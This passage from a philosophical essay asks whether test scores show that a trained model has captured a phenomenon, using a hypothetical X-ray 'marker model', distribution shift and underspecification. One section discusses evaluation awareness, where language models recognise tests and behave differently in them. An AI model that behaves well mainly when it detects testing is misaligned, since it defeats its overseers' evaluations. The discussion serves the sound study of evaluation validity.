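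He therefore proposes counting cases whose inputs resemble the actual input and whose answers are, or should be, of a similar kind. The range of cases must not be tiny. Someone who adds two numbers instead of multiplying them gets 2 × 2 right, so this method would count as perfectly reliable if the range contained only that problem.

Requiring complete consistency within a fixed range can also be too demanding. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever it answers "2", it must give the same answer for every realistic image within a fixed distance. Suppose also that a picture of a 2 can be changed into a picture of a 7 through a series of realistic images, each within that distance of the last. If the model answers "2" for the first image, it must also answer "2" for the next, and so on up to the 7. If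 such paths connect every pair of realistic images, only a model that always or never answers "2" can meet the requirement. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic requirement is more promising. Buijsman's requirement is roughly of this kind, because it allows some errors within the range.

Fortuna's case is harder for Buijsman. A local range does not by itself exclude accidental reliability, because she may get all the nearby buildings right. He also needs to require that reliability be non-accidental, and he leaves a full account of this requirement to future work. He provisionally suggests that a process is non-accidentally reliable when natural selection, learning or training has adjusted it to its cases. The marker model would then be non-accidentally reliable at Hospital A, because training adjusted it to the films there. This explains why the model succeeds at that hospital, but its success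 still depends on the room plan.

### What a test score guarantees

Statisticians also have to specify a range, and they do it by naming a distribution. If the test cases are independent random draws from one distribution, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, the measured accuracy is probably close to the true accuracy over that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. For *n* test cases, the probability that the two figures differ by *t* or more is at most 2 × exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* shows that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, the measured accuracy is within

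√( ln(2/*d*) / (2*n*) )

of the true one. With 10,000 cases and *d* = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With Hospital A's 1,000 films it would be about 4.3 points.

The inequality holds for any distribution and any model, however the model works inside, but its conditions are easy to break. Grote and colleagues point out that the full guarantee holds only if developers use a test set once. If a team tests 100 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, a margin that covers all 100 at once is about 2.0 points. The cases may also not be independent. If the 10,000 films came from 2,000 patients with five films each, and the model was always right or wrong about all five, the effective number of cases would be 2,000 and the margin about 3.0 points. Even when the conditions are met, the guarantee is a probability that applies before the cases are drawn, so an unlucky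 draw can still mislead.

Even when all these conditions hold, the inequality gives no information about another distribution. The guarantee covers next year's films at the same hospital only if they come from the same distribution as the test films. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that assuming this makes the justification circular when a machine has to learn a true probability, such as a patient's real chance of being ill. Counting the machine's errors would require knowing whether each forecast equalled the true probability. The outcomes do not show this, because a patient may turn out to be ill whether the chance was 60% or 70%. The assumption of identical distributions fills this gap by treating all the samples as sharing a single true probability, but that is already a claim about what the machine was supposed to learn.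 If its forecast then matches the truth, the machine is, according to Kim and Kang, "at best accidentally right".

This argument does not apply directly to a diagnostic score, since the staff can compare each answer with the patient's diagnosis without knowing any true probability. Kim and Kang also object that such a guarantee holds whatever the data contain. That is true of the margin, which is 1.4 points for any 10,000 films, but the accuracy figure comes from the films. Their own standard is very strict. It requires proof from a machine's record, with no general assumption about the data, that the machine's estimates will converge on the truth, and their example of a learnable case involves a finite, idealised collection of text. Still, they are right that no finite record establishes the assumption. A hospital also needs another reason to expect next year's films to be similar, such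 as knowing that the rooms and machines will stay the same.

### Hospital B

Suppose a second hospital, Hospital B, buys both of Hospital A's models. As at Hospital A, half of its patients are ill, and the lesion matches the patient's condition in 90% of films. But Hospital B assigns patients to X-ray rooms without regard to what doctors suspect, so the marker matches the patient's condition in only 50% of films. In 1,000 films from each hospital, the marker appears as follows.

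| Patient and film | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with marker | 475 | 250 |
| Ill, without marker | 25 | 250 |
| Healthy, with marker | 25 | 250 |
| Healthy, without marker | 475 | 250 |

The marker model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance, while the lesion model's stays at 90%. The two-feature model from Hospital A does as badly as the marker model because it follows the marker whenever the features conflict, which they now do on half of the films. On those films, the model still gives its answer a probability of about 68%, but it is right only 10% of the time.

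The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, we add up the absolute differences between the two frequencies of each kind of case and halve the total. Here each of the four rows differs by 225 films in 1,000, so the differences add up to 0.9 and the distance is 0.45. The lesions don't change the result, because they have the same relation to the illness at both hospitals and are independent of the marker once we know the patient's condition.

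The distance is also the largest possible difference between the two hospitals in how often any one set of cases occurs. If both hospitals count the same answers as correct, the cases a model gets right are one such set, so its accuracy cannot differ between the hospitals by more than the distance, which is 45 percentage points here. The marker model loses exactly that much, so no smaller limit holds for every model. The lesion model has the same limit but loses nothing, so we cannot tell from the distance alone which models the difference between the hospitals will affect.

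For real images, the limit is usually too loose to help. In the study of pneumonia at three hospital systems, a network identified the source of nearly every X-ray from two of them. That is possible only if the distance between the two sources is close to 1, its maximum, so the limit is nearly 100 points.

A correlation that holds in one context can also reverse in another. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which an object's shape determined its label, while its colour matched the label with a probability that the experimenters could change. They reversed this probability in the test data, so if colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, it matched only 2% of the time in testing. As colour matched the label more often in training, an ordinary model's training accuracy rose towards 99%, while its test accuracy fell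 to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% in both training and testing. The experimenters designed the reversal to be as damaging as possible, so the result does not show how large such a fall usually is.

### Equal scores and different models

At Hospital A the marker model was chosen because it scored higher. If the marker had matched the patient's condition in 90% of the films, as the lesion did, both models would have scored 90%, and a procedure that looked only at scores could have returned either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test cases from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the situation in which the highest-scoring rule itself uses a correlate. An underspecified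 procedure does not ensure that training will find a sound rule, even if one scores as high as any other.

To see how much this matters, they trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers involved, such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which examine how a model behaves on cases chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way. Fifty networks trained on ImageNet gave these results.

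| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images, and a network's ordinary score poorly predicted its pixelated score. The random numbers account for only a small part of the failure, because all the networks did badly on pixelated images. Accuracy fell from 76% to 20%, while the networks differed from one another by only a few points.

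D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They made ten versions that differed only in their random weights at the start of the last stage of training. The versions' AUC varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation. Two of the versions also produced almost equally accurate probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of their probabilities differed clearly for the new one.

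D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The experimenters then measured how closely each version's links between pronouns and occupations matched the actual percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and accuracy barely predicted which ones did. The training procedure and the score were therefore not enough to predict how a particular version would treat a sentence about a female engineer.

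### When a better score carries over

Despite these results, there is strong evidence that a test score is often useful outside its own distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each on cases from its training distribution and from a different one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. In most comparisons, the points lay close to a straight line, so models that did better on familiar cases also did better on unfamiliar ones.

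R² measures how closely the points fit a line, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and a new set of photographs collected in much the same way, and 0.984 for satellite images from earlier and later years. For animal photographs from different automatic cameras, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training examples generally moved it along the line rather than away from it.

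This is good evidence that choosing the model with the higher score is often sensible. However, models usually lost accuracy in the new setting, even when their ranking hardly changed. The ranking also does not carry over in every case. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were about 95% accurate on samples from the hospitals that supplied training data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new one.

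Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data, as the marker model does at Hospital B. They point out that researchers often keep only the models with the best scores on familiar data, and so may discard the ones that would have done best on unfamiliar data without testing them on it.

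Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels, together with irrelevant features, can produce the same reversal. In one experiment they coloured pictures of digits so that colour was weakly associated with the label. When few labels were wrong, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a cleaner test set with a weaker colour association rose together, but when many were wrong, one fell as the other rose. A model can fit wrongly labelled examples only by using something other than the digit. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the reversal disappeared if the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted all the wrong labels.

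The tests that support the straight-line pattern may not reveal whether a model relies on a correlate. If the correlate is as common and as helpful in the second set of data as in the first, a model that relies on it will do well on both. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a change of distribution exposes this reliance. They found that the straight-line pattern disappears under those conditions, and that most of the leading test sets still show it. On their account, these tests change many things about the data but not the correlates that would cause errors. Hospital B would be a useful test of the marker model, but a hospital with Hospital A's room plan and different X-ray machines might not be.

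An average can also hide the problem within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 films from another source. Across the models, accuracy on the familiar films correlated with accuracy on the new ones at 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search for new films on which this relation was reversed, and it found a group of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. The positive correlation overall must therefore have come from the remaining films. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

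The program searched for a reversal, so it might have found one by chance. To guard against this, the researchers searched with some models and checked the result with others. Groups of films chosen at random kept the upward trend, and the films that models most often got wrong showed little trend either way. The reversal therefore seems to be real, although the search does not show which feature causes it. The size of the group showing a reversal also varied a great deal. For pictures of objects in different artistic styles, the largest was only 250 of 3,929 images.

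In Jarvis's article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but a negative correlation across many models does not by itself show that the best model on average is the worst on that data. Salaudeen and colleagues also write in the published abstract that the upward trend "can be" a product of averaging, which is more cautious than the "is often" of an earlier version. The language models in this study, which ranged from BERT to GPT-2, were small and old by current standards, so the results give little direct information about the largest models of 2026.

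### A cue that exists only in tests

With large language models, the test can be a different context from ordinary use. Test questions may be unusually tidy or describe situations too convenient to be real, and some models state in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model's behaviour depends on cues that are present throughout the test but absent in ordinary use, its score may not reflect how it behaves in use. For example, a model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests that look like a test and 80% of those that do not. If every test question looks like a test, the model will score about 99%. Ten thousand such questions would determine that figure to within 1.4 points, but they would not reveal the 80% refusal rate for other requests.

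The error can go in either direction because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no real consequences. There is fairly good evidence that models can distinguish tests from use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read off a piece of information. In every model, a probe on the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. But the probes may have detected a difference in topic or style between the two sets of prompts. As with the network that identified hospitals from their X-rays, finding the information inside a model does not show that the model's answers depend on it.

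*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, which found that detecting a test and behaving differently in one are only loosely related. Of 15 correlations between the measures, only one was statistically significant. A model that is good at recognising tests may therefore behave no differently in them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that safety scores can look better partly because a model recognises the test.

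Some developers now check for this by comparing tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being in a test during evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A high rate in testing would have suggested that the questions looked artificial. The developers acknowledge that a low rate is much less informative, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

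## Why more correct answers of the same kind cannot settle the question

Testing at Hospital B exposes the marker model at once, but staff at Hospital A might want to identify their model without sending it anywhere. Suppose they install one of their two models, lose the record of which one it was, and test it on more films to find out. Their success depends much more on which films they use than on how many.

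Suppose also that a colleague thought the 140 films on which the marker and the lesion point to different answers looked ambiguous, and removed them. On the other 860 films the two models give the same answers, 855 right and 5 wrong, so either one would score 99.4%. Removing the ambiguous films has raised the score, but none of the remaining films can show which model is installed.

### Ten films or ten thousand

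Bayes's theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the general rule:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the probability that the model reads the lesion divided by the probability that it reads the marker. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the model's answers if it reads the lesion divided by their probability if it reads the marker.

1. Where the lesion and the marker agree, both hypotheses give the model's answer the same probability.
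2. An answer changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities.
3. So the model's answers on such films leave the odds where they were, however many films there are.

Suppose that 95% of the time, a model gives the answer indicated by the feature it uses, and otherwise it gives the other answer. On a film where the features agree, the expected answer has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and stays 1 however many such films are added. On a deciding case, where the features indicate different answers, an answer that matches the lesion has a probability of 0.95 if the model uses the lesion and 0.05 if it uses the other feature. The ratio is 19, and two independent cases of this kind give 19 × 19 = 361.

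The table shows the odds that the model relies on the lesion rather than the marker, for someone who starts with even odds and for someone who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the marker. The second person might know that the marker predicts better and is probably easier to learn.

| Answers observed | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1 to 1 | Starting from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers on 10 films where the features agree | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
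| Expected answers on 10,000 such films | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| One deciding case, following the lesion | 19 | 19 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Two deciding cases, both following the lesion | 361 | 361 to 1 | 36.1 to 1 |
| Two deciding cases, one following each feature | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The films on which the features agree do provide evidence against guessing. A model that guessed would give ten expected answers in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, while a model that follows either feature would do so about 60% of the time. Ten such answers therefore favour "it reads the lesion" over "it guesses" by about 613 to 1, and they favour "it reads the marker" over "it guesses" by the same ratio. A long record may feel like evidence of capture because it does support the claim that the model reads the lesion, even though it supports the rival claim equally well.

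Premise 2 follows from the theorem, but premise 1 can fail, because a model that relies on one feature may follow it more consistently than a model that relies on the other. If markers are easy to see, a marker model might follow its feature 99% of the time and a lesion model only 90%. Each expected answer would favour the marker model by 1.1 to 1, and a hundred in a row would favour it by nearly 14,000 to 1, so an unbroken record would be evidence against capture. The figure of 361 also holds only if the cases are independent, and two films of the same patient taken a minute apart would add little more than one.

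### Deciding cases inside a pooled score

Often the data already contain the cases that would settle the question, but a single score hides them. If the marker at Hospital A were only as accurate as the lesion, the two models would have equal scores but give opposite answers on 180 of the 1,000 films. Anyone who looked at those 180 films separately could tell the models apart.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found deciding cases of this kind among X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network's AUC for this condition on the NIH films was 0.87. When a radiologist looked through its mistakes, many of the cases it had missed turned out to have no chest tube. The researchers then scored the two groups separately, and the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those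 without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had tubes, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. (The three figures do not quite fit together. If all of them used the same comparison films, the overall AUC would be about 0.91.)

This gap does not prove that the network relied on tubes, because treated collapses may also be larger and easier to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports a comparison limited to small collapses, so size can hardly explain the difference between its results with and without a tube. Most of the models did well when a tube was present. Without one, none did better than guessing when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the models' existing features, though retraining the models themselves improved the results.

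Poor performance on a subgroup does not always mean that a system relies on a correlate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that found 98% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones, and the obvious explanation is that subtle fractures are hard to see. To test for reliance on a correlate, someone has to think of a subgroup in which the correlate is missing or misleading. A program can sometimes help find one. When the researchers grouped the cases of collapsed lung by the network's internal features, without using any information about tubes, 17% of the group with many errors had tubes, compared with 84% of the group with few. The same method found nothing useful in a set of bone X-rays.

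Averaging over several diagnoses can hide even more. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The correct answer to half of them was "yes". The most accurate model, MedGemma-4B, was right 70% of the time. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung lacks air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it, and it found only 38% of collapsed lungs. Two other models found none of the 432 collapsed lungs, but their overall accuracy of 52% and 53% was already a clear warning.

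A pooled score can suggest that a model is using something other than the genuine feature if the score is higher than that feature should allow. A model that reads only the lesion should get about 900 of Hospital A's 1,000 films right, because the lesion is misleading on the rest. If the unidentified model gets 950 right on 1,000 new films, that result is about 18 million times as probable for a marker model as for a lesion model. The pneumonia network's score was suspicious for a similar reason, since it was higher on two hospitals' films together than on either hospital's alone. But this reasoning requires knowing how well a model could score using only genuine signs of disease. If the films also contained a real sign that doctors had overlooked, a model might score 95% without using the marker.

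### Three ways a correct model can mislead

Oh and Jin make a related argument against a common scientific practice. Researchers train a model to make predictions, use an explanation method to find which features it relies on, and infer that these features belong to the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that the model may be reliable and the explanation faithful, meaning that it describes the model correctly. But they deny that reliability and faithfulness together justify a claim about the phenomenon's causal structure, and they work through three cases.

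A spurious correlate is easiest to detect when it stops predicting the right answer in data from other sources. For example, some Covid detectors responded to laterality markers, the labels on an X-ray that show left or right. The explanation method picked out these markers in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs, and people could tell which was spurious only because they knew where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for. Still, testing on X-rays from other hospitals revealed that something was wrong.

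Suppose the correlate holds in every population anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest the patient's position during the X-ray as an example. Some of the positioning depends on the direction of the beam, but the rest was consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets of the Covid study. With only two datasets, this is just a possible example, but the argument does not depend on it. If one model relies on the lungs and another on the posture, and the two features always agree, the models make the same predictions and get the same test results.

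If posture stops matching the condition of the lungs in a new population, the model that relies on posture starts to make mistakes, which shows that posture was a correlate that fails elsewhere. If the two still match, the posture model and the lung model keep identical records. More data therefore rule out only the correlates that happen to fail in the populations added. A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would reveal which feature a model used, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone would have to create the case or know where to look for it, and that takes knowledge of the disease or the posture that is not in the record.

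In Oh and Jin's last case there is no correlate. The model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, but it may still work differently inside. Imagine two programs that predict the tides perfectly. One calculates the pull of the moon and the sun on the water, and the other adds up repeating curves fitted to old measurements. A faithful explanation would describe how tides arise only for the first program. A scientist with just one of the programs would have the same evidence in either case, a perfect record and an accurate description of the program. Oh and Jin conclude that if she takes the description to be true of the tides and is right, she is right by luck.

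Oh and Jin go too far when they say that credentials that would be just as good if a belief were false cannot justify it when it is true. By that standard almost no evidence would justify anything, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Their conclusion does not depend on this claim. If both hypotheses about the structure of the tides make a perfect record equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the record gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

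Developers might respond by building causal assumptions into the model, so that it can use only the features and connections they believe the phenomenon has. For instance, Hospital A could crop the corner out of every film so that the model could not use the marker. Oh and Jin accept that such constraints work, but point out that when the staff design the model, they must already know that the marker is not part of the disease. They do not learn this from the model's success.

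A constraint also specifies a model's structure only to a certain level of detail. Cropping the films excludes the marker but leaves open how the model recognises a lesion. A stricter design could require it to find the lesion first and then judge its size, without specifying how it does either. If the developers specified every detail, the structure would certainly match their theory, but they would learn nothing about the mechanism from the model because they would have written all of it themselves. This is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to learn how a disease works, but it matters much less to a hospital that only wants to exclude the marker.

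### Grue and underdetermination

Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this problem in 1955. In Sober's version, from *No Model, No Inference*, an object is "grue" at a given time if it is green and the time is before now, or if it is blue and the time is now or later. Every emerald anyone has examined was green, so it was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that emeralds will be green from now on, and the second implies that they will be blue.

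Sober uses Bayes's theorem to show that the past observations raise the probability of both claims. Suppose "green" starts at 20%, "grue" starts at 2%, and there was a 40% chance that the emeralds examined so far would all be green. The probabilities then rise to 50% and 5%. "Green" is still ten times as probable as "grue", but only because it started out ten times as probable.

The hypothesis that the system reads the marker resembles the grue hypothesis, since it fits the tested films and differs from its rival only on untested ones. But the hospital is in a worse position than the gemmologist. We know of nothing that would turn emeralds blue, so "grue" starts with a tiny probability. Markers do appear on the films, and training often favours them, so the wrong hypothesis may start out more probable.

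Sober also shows that observations can support a generalisation without supporting a prediction about the next case. Suppose someone fills an urn with three balls, tossing a coin to decide whether each is red or green. If the first two balls drawn are green, the probability that all three are green rises from 1/8 to 1/2, but the last ball is still as likely to be red as green. (In Sober's own example each ball goes back into the urn, so the result does not strictly hold, because the next ball may be one already seen.) Likewise, 10,000 right answers make it more probable that a model is right about all 10,001 films in a collection, partly because it has only one film left to get wrong.

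Philosophers of science use the term contrastive underdetermination for cases like these, where the same evidence may support more than one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares it to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. The choice between marker and lesion is open only until somebody finds a deciding case. But Newton's physics predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so we could not find out which is true by observation. Nor could we distinguish the two tide programs by their outputs, though we could inspect how they work and compare that with what physicists know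 about tides.

The physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that any experiment could decide conclusively between two theories. Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which contradicted the prediction of the theory that light is a stream of particles. Duhem argued that the mistake might lie in one of the theory's other assumptions, and that even if light was not a stream of particles, it did not have to be a wave. Both points apply to deciding cases. If a model answers "healthy" for a film with a lesion and no marker, the lesion may have been too faint. If it answers "ill", it may have relied on the patient's shoulders. Assuming that the model slips 5% of the time accounts for the first possibility but not the second, so the ratio of 19 favours the lesion over the marker but not over every other feature.

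### Background knowledge and simplicity

The likelihood argument leaves open the odds before testing, which can be very uneven. Sober thinks we prefer "green" to "grue" because we hold theories about the world, perhaps that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. He denies that simplicity is in itself a reason to prefer "green". He also rejects Goodman's solution, which favours words like "green" that people have long used in successful predictions, because how people have used a word is not evidence about emeralds.

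The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar point that Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin make about rival theories in general. Two theories can have the same observable consequences but different amounts of support, because one may follow from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), Norton goes further and argues that a story contrived to match all our experience, such as one about a deceiving demon, gets no support from that experience.

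These replies work well against contrived cases like grue and demons, but the marker is actually printed on the films, and there is independent evidence that networks learn such features. Background knowledge can still settle the matter for some systems. Someone who builds a mercury thermometer knows that mercury expands when it warms, and does not need a thousand readings to be confident that the thermometer responds to temperature. This knowledge establishes capture in the weaker sense, but not the stronger.

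For a trained network, background knowledge may favour the correlate instead. So may simplicity, given the simplicity bias in training.

### Success as a miracle

Another objection is that a system could hardly succeed in many different situations unless it had captured something real. Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) applies this no-miracles argument to AI systems such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. It concludes only that predictive success is evidence of "quasi-representations" inside the system, which would count as representations if they were about something. In an earlier version of the argument, the conclusion was that the system had full representations.

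The argument requires that models probably succeed if they have captured their phenomenon and probably fail if they have not. Critics object that even this is not enough. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have captured their phenomenon and 90% of these succeed, while only 10% of the other 950 do. Then 45 successful models have captured their phenomenon and 95 have not, so a successful model has probably not captured its phenomenon. Defenders reply that the overall success rate helps to determine how many models have. With the same two percentages, if 30% of all the models in a field succeed, then a quarter must have captured their phenomenon, and a successful model has a 75% chance of being one of them. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires knowing the two percentages first. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) concludes that the argument's force depends on the discipline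 and on how stable its theories are. For trained models, it must also depend on how common useful correlates are in the data.

At Hospital A, it is not improbable that a model would succeed without capturing the phenomenon. Bas van Fraassen has said that the success of science is no miracle, because only successful theories survive. Whether or not this is right about science, it describes the marker model well. Training kept the model because its answers were correct, and they will continue to be correct as long as the room plan stays the same.

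Success across varied cases is much better evidence if they include some in which the likely correlates of the right answer would no longer match it. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, did extremely well in 2020 on proteins whose shapes nobody had yet published, and it is hard to think of a superficial feature that would explain this. So there is good reason to think it has captured protein structure in the weaker sense. But it relies heavily on comparisons with related proteins, and its success does not show that its steps correspond to those by which a protein folds.

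Philosophers disagree about how much more to claim for such systems. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that they often understand their targets, because their internal models track real regularities, but that this understanding falls short of scientific understanding. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that, on demanding accounts of representation, standard networks do not represent their targets at all.

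A theory that is strictly false can still make impressive predictions. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where an unseen planet must be, and so discovered Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by a planet they named Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity. The two theories give nearly the same predictions for most of the solar system, and Mercury's orbit was a case that helped decide between them.

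### A correlate that never fails

Someone who only wants predictions may ask what is wrong with a model whose correlate never fails. Oh and Jin grant that a good record can justify believing a model's predictions without any account of why they are right. Van Fraassen similarly thinks that science aims to find theories that are right about everything observable, whether or not they are true. If he is right, a predictor's failure to capture the phenomenon in the stronger sense may not matter.

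The objection is less effective against the weaker sense. If the feature never fails because a stable cause ties it to the phenomenon, then the system has captured the phenomenon in the weaker sense, and the feature was not a mere correlate. If no stable cause ties them together, "it never fails" is a prediction about cases that nobody has seen. Critics of van Fraassen's view similarly argue that believing a theory will be right about all future observations goes beyond the evidence. He answers that this is a smaller risk than believing the theory is true. That seems correct, but the staff at Hospital A are worried about this smaller risk, because they need to know whether next year's markers will still appear on the films of the patients who are ill.

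## Whether a good record can be enough

Doctors take comparable risks when they prescribe a drug that works for reasons nobody fully understands. This is common, but a randomised trial can still establish that such a drug works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine could treat opaque computer models in the same way. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines this idea. Researchers have begun to run such trials of AI. In one, they randomly assigned 80,033 women attending breast screening to have their images read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the staff had much less work in the second.

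A trial like this is good evidence about the clinics that took part. But if Hospital A ran a trial on its own patients, the marker would match the disease as well as ever, so the marker model would do well. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that people usually notice a shortcut only after the system starts making mistakes.

### Humphreys's definition and his objection

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a reliable process as one that produces a high proportion of accurate outputs. On his account, an instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact if a reliable process formed its output and the output accurately represents that fact, or another fact that entails it. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) describes this as the frequency version of Goldman's theory applied to computers. The account does not exclude accidental success, because the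 marker model meets its conditions at Hospital A whenever the model's answer is right.

Humphreys himself thought a high proportion of correct answers was not enough, but for a different reason. He imagined a man called Roger who is nearly always right about which photographs show a cube, but occasionally looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. One such mistake hardly changes Roger's success rate, yet Humphreys thought it would undermine our confidence in his other answers. Durán describes a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

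Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996, about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software tried to store a number representing horizontal velocity in a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Durán treats the failure as a rare, serious error, but it seems closer to accidental reliability. The software had worked because Ariane 4's flight path kept the number small, and it would presumably have failed every time on Ariane 5's path. A single serious error can therefore be a rare slip or the first case from a new range of inputs, and the old success rate predicts future performance only if the error was a slip.

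### Reliability indicators

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that matters for justifying the result. Large computer simulations are opaque to everyone, because they involve far more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for Trust* that nobody has to check them. Under their view, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process.

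Goldman's example of an espresso machine illustrates the value of reliability. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. That does not follow if a bad machine made one good cup by luck. The marker model is an awkward case for this argument, because Hospital A could keep the model but change its room plan.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. They suggest four sources of such reasons:

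- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for a result that several different models share and for the common structure that produces it
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

These sources must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot tell where the chain of reliable processes ends. Robustness analysis also requires models that differ in relevant ways. Fifty networks trained on Hospital A's films would probably agree because they had all learned to use the marker.

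*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and distinguishes three types of reliability indicator. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, including the theories, concepts and expert knowledge that people build into an algorithm. The third is social, and includes debate about the outputs, attempts to replicate them, and their acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities. Durán compares this to a microscope, which people trust because it was built according to the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what those users report. Duede (2022), however, argues that we cannot justify belief in the reliability of deep learning in the way we justify belief in instruments or experts.

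Durán also prefers propensity to frequency, so he would not call an algorithm reliable just because its record was excellent. This is an improvement for our purposes, but someone still has to infer the propensity from the indicators and choose the range.

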